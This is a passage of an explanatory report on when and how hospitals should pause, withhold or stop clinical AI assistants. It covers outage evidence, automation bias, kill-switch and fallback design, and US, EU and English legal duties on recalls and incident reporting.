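The three studies show that doctors' unassisted performance can be lower than a hospital expects, but not that it usually is. Searching a video for growths is also different from working out why a patient is breathless. In Scientific American, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, says that there is no established solution to loss of skill. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are nevertheless introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' independent judgment. A hospital could schedule regular days without the assistant to give doctors practice and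 see how they perform.

### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 on their chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set the alert threshold at 6. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", according to Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee on such tools (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

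Singh and his co-authors later checked whether the nurses were right. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The total number of alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

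Michigan did not need to prove the model wrong before pausing the alerts. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the extra alerts may have been accurate. But an accurate alert helps a patient only if a nurse has time to respond. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections, so it might not suit patients with COVID-19.

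The pause probably did less harm than pausing a better model would have. In an evaluation of nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Staff therefore had to assess about eight patients to find one case. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. The other third did trigger an alert, and some of them may have been treated sooner because of it. Wong and colleagues counted alerts rather than outcomes, so their figures can't show whether the pause helped or harmed patients.

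Baptist Health South Florida had little to lose when it dropped an AI "care navigator" meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it recommended urgent or emergency care to people who had better options.

### What computer outages can and can't teach

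Computer failures also take decision support away from doctors, usually without warning. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The researchers were already scanning the hospitals' internet addresses to detect cyberattacks, so they could see which services stopped responding. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including systems for monitoring unborn babies and viewing scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

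Tully and colleagues measured lost services, but other research gives some idea of the harm to patients. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government website on patient safety, summarizes a six-year study of surgical patients whose hospital lost access to its electronic records for more than an hour. These patients spent longer in the operating room and longer in hospital afterwards, but the researchers found no significant link with death within 30 days. During another set of outages, laboratory tests took an average of 20 minutes longer, according to slides from the National Center for Human Factors in Healthcare. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, about a failure that lasted several days in a Swedish county, notes that the medical literature describes few such events.

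Some kinds of harm are worse in an outage than in a planned stop. During an outage, doctors may lose the chart, the test results and the ability to order a scan. They keep all of these when a hospital stops only its assistant. Staff can also prepare for a planned stop and schedule it for a quiet hour.

Studies of short outages also understate harm that builds up slowly. If an assistant catches 3 diagnoses a day that would otherwise be missed, a six-hour outage would add fewer than one missed diagnosis, which a study could hardly detect. A three-week stop would add 63. The lack of a link between outages and deaths in the surgical study is therefore little reassurance to a hospital that plans to switch off a useful tool for weeks.

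The need for preparation does carry over. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computer systems, and that the substitute procedures make medical errors more likely. Recovery can also be slow, as it was after the CrowdStrike failure, when technicians had to repair each affected computer by hand. A hospital should be able to switch an assistant off and back on from one place.

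### Doctors who follow wrong advice

The share of wrong recommendations that doctors act on matters as much as the error rate. If doctors acted on 60% of wrong recommendations instead of 30%, the break-even error rate in the calculation would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

Automation bias can lead doctors to defer to an algorithm even when their own judgment would have been correct. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that suggest how this happens. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI support. In the other, doctors reading breast X-rays were worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Both experiments studied how doctors search images, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how often its doctors follow a wrong diagnosis.

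Fear of blame may add to the effect. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that a doctor who overrules the AI and makes a mistake has to defend that choice, so agreeing may seem less risky. An untraceable suggestion makes this worse because the doctor has no source to check and therefore fewer grounds for objecting.

A hospital with a good log can estimate the share itself by collecting suggestions that reviewers later judged wrong and counting how many the doctors followed. But this count includes doctors who would have made the same mistake without the suggestion. Bern's log had the same problem, because many of the lactate tests that followed an alarm would probably have happened anyway.

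### Options between running and stopping

The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that a panel at a hospital conference described autonomy for AI tools as "a dial, not a switch". A hospital's response when something goes wrong is also a matter of degree. Once the hospital has preserved the evidence, it has at least five options.

| Option | What doctors see | What the hospital needs beforehand |
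|---|---|---|
| Label | Every suggestion, with a warning if its origin is missing | Software that detects a missing record before display |
| Withhold a subset | Only suggestions with a complete record | The same software, and a notice telling staff what is missing |
| Run silently | Nothing, although the model still runs and the log still fills | A switch between the model and the screen, and a person to read urgent output |
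| Return to an earlier version | Suggestions from the older version | A stored copy that works with today's drug codes and guidelines |
| Stop | Nothing | A tested fallback |

A label is the mildest option and depends on doctors paying attention to it. Suppose it makes them ignore half of the untraceable suggestions, right and wrong alike. In the invented example, the net benefit would be 2.67 a day, which is better than changing nothing but worse than withholding. If a missed diagnosis is more than ten times as harmful as a wrong action, however, the 0.06 catches a day among the untraceable suggestions would outweigh the 0.6 wrong actions, and the hospital should show those suggestions with a warning instead of withholding them.

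Running the system silently lets the hospital measure the error rate without exposing patients to bad advice. But the log will eventually contain a correct warning about a patient in danger that the hospital has chosen not to show. At least one clinician should therefore read the most urgent output and call the ward if necessary.

Going back to an earlier version lets doctors keep most of the help. It's a poor choice if the fault is older than the update or lies outside the model, in the log or the guideline library. The older version may also have become unsafe in storage. A changed drug code disabled Boston's thyroid alert, and one could do the same to a model that the hospital brings back after a year. Running the older version on last month's charts first would reveal many such problems.

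A hospital can also reduce what an AI agent may do on its own. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of a health system in Aurora, Colorado, says in Becker's article *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) that the health system's AI can prepare an order, but a clinician has to click "accept". A hospital that had let an agent act without this approval could go back to requiring it.

Wu and colleagues built this into ClinGuard, their proposed system for supervising clinical agents. It would automatically lower an agent's permitted level of independence, one type of task at a time, and new settings would run silently until clinicians had reviewed them. Each action the system carries out would also come with a plan for reversing it. This is important when an agent is stopped partway through a task, for example after it has booked a scan but before it has told the ward. Wu and colleagues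 have demonstrated parts of ClinGuard on old records but have not tested it in live care.

### What has to be ready before launch

Bruce (2026), in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that leaders at Parkview Health and other health systems now want the off switch designed before a tool is launched. This makes sense because the options for stopping a tool depend on how engineers build it. If the vendor's software sends suggestions straight to the screen, for example, the hospital may have no way to run it silently.

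A **tested fallback** has to do the same job as the tool. For a suspected lung clot, doctors can use the Wells score, a standard checklist. The patient in the pulmonary embolism case gets 1.5 points for a heart rate above 100 and 1.5 for surgery in the past four weeks. If the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis, she adds 3 points for a total of 6, and any total above 4 leads straight to a CT scan. Otherwise the total stays at 3 and the patient gets a D-dimer test, where a high result leads to the same scan.

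But doctors fill in the Wells score only after they suspect a clot. The assistant raised the possibility unprompted, so paper Wells forms would not replace it. A better fallback would be a question about clots on the triage form for every breathless patient. The hospital could test this fallback by hiding the assistant's output from staff on one ward for a day, then comparing the results with that output.

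**Staff notice** prevents doctors who are used to seeing an alert when a patient is in danger from taking a blank screen to mean that the patient is safe. Users seldom report a missing alert, as the Boston malfunctions showed, so the hospital can't expect them to notice on their own that the assistant has stopped. The screen should show that the assistant is off, when it was turned off, and what to use instead. The hospital may also have to notify regulators, the vendor or patients.

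A named person with authority to stop the tool has to be available at night and at weekends. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, recommends a committee whose members understand both the AI and its use in care. The American Hospital Association adds that such a committee needs the power to refuse and has to meet often enough to keep up. A committee is suitable for deciding whether to restart a tool, but one that meets monthly can't respond in time to a fault found on a Saturday night. One senior doctor on each shift should be able to stop the tool without asking permission, and nobody should punish that doctor if the tool turns out to have been working properly.

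**Automatic triggers** are faster than people, but they raise false alarms. Suppose the hospital in the example normally has 20 untraceable suggestions a day and uses the usual control limit of 20 + 3√20, or 33.4. By chance alone, the count will exceed this limit on about one day in 370. If the hospital monitors 50 independent measures of this kind, it will have a false alarm about once a week. If every alarm stopped the assistant for a day, this would lead to about 150 missed diagnoses a year.

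Requiring two high days in a row would nearly eliminate these false alarms but would add a day's delay. When 10% of all recommendations are wrong, that delay leads to 30 more wrong actions. A reasonable compromise is to let the software take a mild step immediately, such as withholding unmatched suggestions, and have the doctor on duty decide within an hour whether to go further. An automatic full stop makes more sense for an agent that can change a drug dose without a doctor's approval.

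### The case for an immediate stop

A hospital that doesn't know where its recommendations come from may not know how often they are wrong, so it can't be confident in any of the numbers it uses to judge whether stopping the system would protect patients. This is most serious if an intruder could be altering the output. Ordinary errors tend to show up in a random sample, but an intruder could change the advice for only a few patients, so finding no errors in 30 reviewed cases would not rule out tampering.

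The same concern applies when the commercial source of a recommendation is hidden. Practice Fusion's opioid alert fired more than 200,000 times a day on average, and its errors were correlated by design because every doctor who saw its menu got the same biased advice. A hospital that discovered the sponsor would have had no reason to leave the alert on while it measured the exact error rate.

A stop is also easier to undo than many of the actions it prevents. In the invented example, a two-day stop causes at most 6 missed diagnoses if the assistant is sound. If 10% of its recommendations are wrong, the stop prevents 60 wrong actions. Each extra day of use would also add 1,000 recommendations to review later, and some would already be in discharge summaries and problem lists.

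### The case for continued use

A hospital can lose the record of where a recommendation came from for ordinary reasons, such as a defect in the logging software. Such a defect need not affect the model, and if the hospital stops using an accurate assistant because of it, patients are harmed over a record-keeping problem.

Hospitals may also stop tools too readily because the harm from stopping them is hard to see. A wrong suggestion is recorded in the chart and may lead to a complaint, but when a doctor misses a clot because the tool was off, there is no record of the alert that would have appeared. A manager who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to stop the tool, even if doing so harms more people.

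The argument against stopping a system is strongest where the doctors who would have to work without it are inexperienced. In the Norwegian trial, the AI helped inexperienced doctors find more polyps but made no significant difference for experienced ones. Stopping a system might therefore do little harm in a teaching hospital full of specialists, but more in a small hospital where one junior doctor covers the night.

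This case depends on knowing that the assistant catches some diagnoses. A hospital that has never measured the benefit can't count 3 diagnoses a day in the assistant's favor, and if the true figure is zero, any wrong action is enough to justify a stop. Hospitals should measure the benefit before a fault appears, as Bern is doing with its randomized trial.

In the pulmonary embolism case, only two of the assistant's about 480 suggestions a day have no matching record, and doctors order many of the same scans without its help. The hospital could start by withholding the unmatched suggestions and asking doctors to review 30 of the others that day. It should stop the assistant if the doctors find several errors, or if the security team can't rule out an intruder.

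## Legal duties when a system is stopped or withdrawn

A US hospital can switch off an AI assistant whenever its staff lose confidence in it. Federal device rules don't require the hospital to ask permission first or report the stop afterwards. The vendor can also end the assistant's use by disabling a model on its own server or telling customers to stop using the product, and sometimes the vendor has to act. A regulator can force a stop but seldom does.

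The other legal requirements depend mainly on whether the software is a medical device. The assistant in the pulmonary embolism case almost certainly is one, but its vendor may have sold it as exempt decision support. A vendor that thinks its product isn't a device will not send reports about it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Corrections and recalls in the United States

The US rules suit physical objects better than software. Federal regulations (eCFR) define a removal as physically taking a device away from where it is used to repair, change or inspect it, and a correction as doing that work without moving the device. A vendor can update or disable the assistant without moving anything, so nearly everything a vendor does to installed software would count as a correction.

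A recall is a correction or removal of a product that the FDA considers illegal and would take legal action against. The same software update can therefore be a recall or not, depending on the agency's view of the fault. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* sets out three classes:

- **Class I:** the product has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm.
- **Class II:** it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
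- **Class III:** it is not likely to cause harm.

If the vendor discovers that version 4.2 sometimes reads another patient's laboratory results and starts sending out a fix to reduce that risk, it has 10 working days to report the correction to the FDA. The eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* requires the report to identify the device, describe what happened, and list any injuries and every customer who received the product. If any of this information is missing, the vendor has to explain why and say when it will send it. The report does not count as an admission that the device hurt anyone.

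A vendor does not have to report a change that improves the product without reducing a risk to health, and the vendor itself decides whether a change fits that description. It must keep a record of any correction it doesn't report, with its reasons, for two years beyond the device's expected life. The FDA can inspect that record, but these rules give the hospital no right to see it. If a vendor described the laboratory fix as a routine improvement, the hospital's assistant could behave differently without the hospital being told why.

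Even a proper recall notice may not be precise enough for an investigator. The device identifier in the vendor's report specifies a version or model, but it might not change when the assistant's hidden instructions or guideline library are changed. The hospital would then need its own log to work out which patients received suggestions from the faulty configuration.

Nearly all recalls are voluntary. If a vendor won't act and the device has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, the FDA can order the vendor to stop distributing it and to instruct hospitals to stop using it. The vendor has a chance to consult the agency first.

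### Reports of harm

Hospitals have reporting duties of their own, but only when a patient has died or suffered serious injury. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives these deadlines:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | A serious injury of this kind | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
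| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 work days |

A hospital may report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but it doesn't have to. The patient's scan showed no clot and she had no known injury, so the hospital has no duty to tell anyone about the untraceable suggestion. It should still tell the vendor in writing, because the vendor's deadlines start only when the vendor becomes aware of the problem.

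### Decision support outside device law

None of these duties applies to software that meets the FDA's exemption criteria. If an exempt tool that matches kidney patients to guideline passages began showing the wrong dose, its vendor could correct the fault without telling other customers or the FDA, unless a contract required it to.

The exemption frees vendors from any duty to warn hospitals about errors in their software, even though vendors are able to do so. One possible defense of this gap is that doctors can check the basis of an exempt tool's advice, but a doctor who catches one wrong dose can't warn forty other hospitals that use the same software.

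Nobody knows how much harm goes unreported as a result. An FDA report in late 2024 listed three adverse events for decision-support tools but gave no information from which to calculate a rate, as McCarty (2024) noted in *FDA recounts problems with CDS, but no denominator offered*. Three events could mean that the tools are very safe or that hardly anyone reports their faults.

### How well the reports identify versions and causes

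Even when the software is a medical device, adverse-event reports about it often leave out basic facts. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports that the FDA received between 2010 and 2023 about devices that use AI. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% for devices in general. These figures don't measure how often reports name the software version, but if a report gives neither the version nor the date, an investigator can't look the version up in the vendor's list of releases.

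Late adverse event reports are a problem for all kinds of devices. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes a study of reports from September 2019 to December 2022. More than a million of them were late or had missing or invalid dates.

The event type stated in a report can also be misleading. Both deaths in Babic's sample involved people who used a blood glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, the manufacturer reported an injury after a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, so the sample contains little information about the hundreds of others.

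Babic and colleagues also identify a fault that individual reports can't reveal. If a model gives 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease and only 30 have it, the model is badly calibrated. No single patient's report would show this, because even a well-calibrated model gives an 80% chance to some patients who don't have the disease. The hospital could find the fault in a log of every suggestion and its outcome.

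Recall records give somewhat more information about causes. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) found that manufacturers attributed 42% of 162 AI device recalls to software design. That category is too broad to show whether the fault was a bad threshold or a bad connection to the laboratory. Another 23% of the recalls listed the cause as "under investigation by firm", compared with 9% for ordinary devices that reached the market by the same route. AI faults may be harder to explain, or manufacturers may have had less time to investigate because many of the AI devices are new.

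*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* classed 75% of 113 recalls as software issues. Some were also provenance failures, in which the software lost scans or sent them to more than one patient's record.

Many recalls also stay open for a long time. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recall events for 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% began within a year of the device's clearance, and 59% were unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. The study left out software updates not labelled as recalls, so it would have missed any fault that a vendor fixed that way.

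Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, combined US reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 9 of the 18 devices with a problem coded "insufficient information", compared with 34 of the other 885. After adjusting for other factors, the team estimated that these devices had about three times the recall rate of the others, but the uncertainty range (0.90 to 12.87) includes no difference. A vague report may hide a serious fault, or devices with serious faults may attract more reports of every kind, including vague ones.

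Lawsuits can depend on these missing details. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes two stroke patients who sued over TruDi, a navigation system for surgeons. One suit alleges that the product was safer before AI was added to its software. The manufacturer replied that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. That is a fair objection, because such reports aren't meant to establish a cause. To test the allegation, a court would need to know which version each surgeon had used and what it displayed.

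### Duties to act under EU law

The EU's AI Act will give both the vendor and the hospital a duty to act. If the vendor of a high-risk system has reason to think it breaks the Act's rules, the vendor must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the hospitals that use it (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*). If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the vendor must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

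The AI Act's terms suit software better than the American terms do. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, in which a recall includes disabling a system that hospitals already have, and a withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching new customers.

Article 26(5) requires the hospital to inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay, and to suspend use, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present such a risk. The wording leaves little room for milder options, such as labelling doubtful suggestions. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the vendor and then the authorities.

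An untraceable suggestion could require the vendor to act without requiring the hospital to stop using the system. A system that can't log events as Article 12 requires breaks the rules even if all its advice is sound, so the vendor would have to repair the logging. The hospital has to suspend use only if it has reason to suspect a risk, and two missing records out of 480 might not be reason enough.

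Article 73 requires vendors to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 if someone has died. But for AI that is itself a medical device, it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an assistant systematically missed clots in one ethnic group, that might count as such a breach. Injuries and deaths are covered by device law, which has similar deadlines and a two-day limit for serious threats to public health. Device law also forbids a manufacturer from altering a device during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. A vendor that overwrote version 4.2 on the evening of the incident could break that rule.

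Articles 20 and 26 apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. Article 73 comes after the postponed chapter on high-risk systems, but it covers only those systems, so it can have little effect on medical devices before the same date. Until then, device law requires vendors to correct faults and report incidents. Some of these duties may still come from device law afterwards, because the European Commission can limit Article 20 where device law protects patients equally well.

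### Advance notice of an interruption

EU device law also requires a manufacturer to give notice if it expects to interrupt or end the supply of a device and can reasonably foresee serious harm as a result. This duty, set out in Article 10a, has been in force since 10 January 2025. Mondaq's *European Commission issues Q&A on the obligation to notify supply interruptions* notes that it covers all medical devices except custom-made ones. The manufacturer must notify the authorities, as well as the hospitals and others it supplies directly, at least six months in advance, except in exceptional circumstances.

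Article 10a's six-month notice rule fits a planned retirement well. If the vendor intends to drop the assistant next year and hospitals rely on it to catch clots, six months would give them time to test a fallback. The rule doesn't fit an emergency stop, because a vendor that has just found a dangerous fault couldn't have foreseen it six months earlier and shouldn't leave the product running while the notice period passes. The exception for exceptional circumstances would probably cover this case, although the vendor should still give notice as soon as it can. Article 10a doesn't apply when the hospital turns the assistant off, because the duty falls only on manufacturers.

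It is less clear whether a vendor interrupts "supply" when it disables a model that hospitals already use through its server. Taylor Wessing's *EU guidance to manufacturers withdrawing a medical device from the EU market* warns that the rule's vague wording may cause significant doubt about which situations it covers. A hospital can avoid the question by putting a notice period in its contract.

### The English safety standards

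Two English standards require hazard logs, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that install the software. Both are mandatory and cover decision support as well as patient records, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club, a UK group for people who work on system safety. They apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so in England they partly fill the gap that exists in the United States.

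DCB0160 covers decommissioning as well as installation and use. A hospital that withdraws the assistant therefore has to consider the dangers of its absence, such as a doctor taking a blank screen to mean that nothing is wrong, and add them to its hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires the vendor's hazard log to track each hazard from detection to monitoring, with timestamps or version control. An investigator could use the vendor's log to find out whether the vendor already knew that the assistant might read the wrong patient's results.

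Both standards may soon change. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation closes on 11 September 2026, and its results will guide the revision. The existing standards remain in force in the meantime.

### After the stop

A hospital's duty to keep evidence continues after it turns the assistant off. In the United States, a hospital that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, so it must suspend automatic deletion of the logs. It should also keep the stopped version in a form that still runs. This is difficult if the vendor rents its language model from another company, because that company may retire the model, and then nobody could replay the case.

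Much of this depends on the contract. Before it buys an assistant, a hospital should ask the vendor to agree to:

- preserve logs and the version in use on written request, including anything that another company holds;
- provide the records of a particular model call within a few days;
- tell the hospital about every correction, including those it doesn't report to a regulator;
- help to identify the patients affected, even after the contract ends;
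- give notice before it disables the assistant, unless waiting would endanger patients.

A vendor may refuse to disclose trade secrets, but the hospital can offer to have an independent expert examine the model under a confidentiality agreement.

Whether the law requires a hospital to tell a patient depends mostly on harm. In England, a hospital has to inform a patient about a safety incident that caused at least moderate harm. In the United States the rules vary by state, and Pennsylvania requires written notice within seven days of a serious event. A needless scan with no injury would probably fall below both thresholds, but the hospital would have good reason to tell the patient anyway. She received radiation and dye, and "possible pulmonary embolism" may still be in her chart, where it could affect her treatment or insurance. Writing to all the patients with one of the 9,600 suggestions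 would alarm many people whose care never changed. The hospital could write only to those whose tests or treatment the fault may have altered and correct the other charts without a letter.

### Liability for stopping and for continuing

A patient could sue a hospital for keeping a diagnostic assistant on or for turning it off. If the hospital keeps it on after doctors have found several wrong suggestions, it can no longer argue that it didn't know about the problem. If it turns the assistant off without telling the night staff and a doctor misses a clot, the patient's lawyer may argue that a careful hospital would have warned the staff and provided a fallback. In both cases, a court would generally ask whether the hospital acted reasonably on what it knew at the time. A short note of the time, the evidence and the options considered is therefore valuable, especially if the decision later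 proves wrong.

In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety measure taken after an injury, such as stopping an AI system, to prove negligence or a defect. Many states have similar rules, so fear that stopping a system will look like an admission of fault is a poor reason to delay. A court may still admit the measure as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was possible if the hospital denies it.

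The vendor faces the same dilemma, because disabling the assistant at every hospital overnight to stop one fault would also take away a tool that some hospitals rely on. A phone line staffed at all hours would reduce that danger more than any liability clause.

### A timeline for the hospital

Suppose the doctors review 30 of the assistant's traceable suggestions and find that four were based on another patient's laboratory results. The hospital, which is in the United States, stops the assistant at 10:00 that morning.

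| Period | What the hospital does | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The senior doctor on duty turns off the suggestions and records the time and reason. Every screen shows that the assistant is off and what to use instead. Nobody restarts or updates the software. | Nothing specific to the stop |
| First day | Staff copy the logs and settings, and suspend deletion. The hospital informs the vendor in writing and asks it to do the same. Doctors start with patients still in the hospital and check whether the fault has hurt anyone. The security team looks for an intruder. | Preservation of evidence, if a lawsuit is likely |
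| First ten working days | The hospital lists the affected patients, checks each day that the fallback works, and asks the vendor which versions had the fault and whether it has reported a correction. | Hospital: report of any death or serious injury. Vendor: report of a correction that reduces a risk to health |
| First months | Doctors review the remaining suggestions, correct charts and inform patients. A committee decides whether to restart, replace or retire the assistant. The hospital stores the old version. | Notice to patients within 60 days of discovery, if an intruder obtained their data |

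Some of the ten-day deadlines start later than 10:00. If the vendor starts sending out a fix on the third working day, its report is due by the thirteenth. If a reviewer learns on the eighth day that a patient died of a clot after the assistant read someone else's normal D-dimer, the hospital's report is due by the eighteenth. The hospital should therefore record when it learned of each injury as well as when it stopped the assistant.

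From August 2028, an EU hospital would also have to tell the vendor and the authorities about the risk without undue delay, which in practice means on the first day. An English hospital would update its hazard log and have its clinical safety officer review the fallback.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for examining clinical AI failures, lists facts to reconstruct in the later review, including the tool's approved and actual use, its verified version and settings, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the fault. Reviewers using the framework also consider whether an inability to reconstruct the event is itself a weakness of the institution. The committee should answer that question before it restarts the assistant. If the laboratory link works again but two suggestions a day still have no matching record, the hospital has repaired only one of the two faults.
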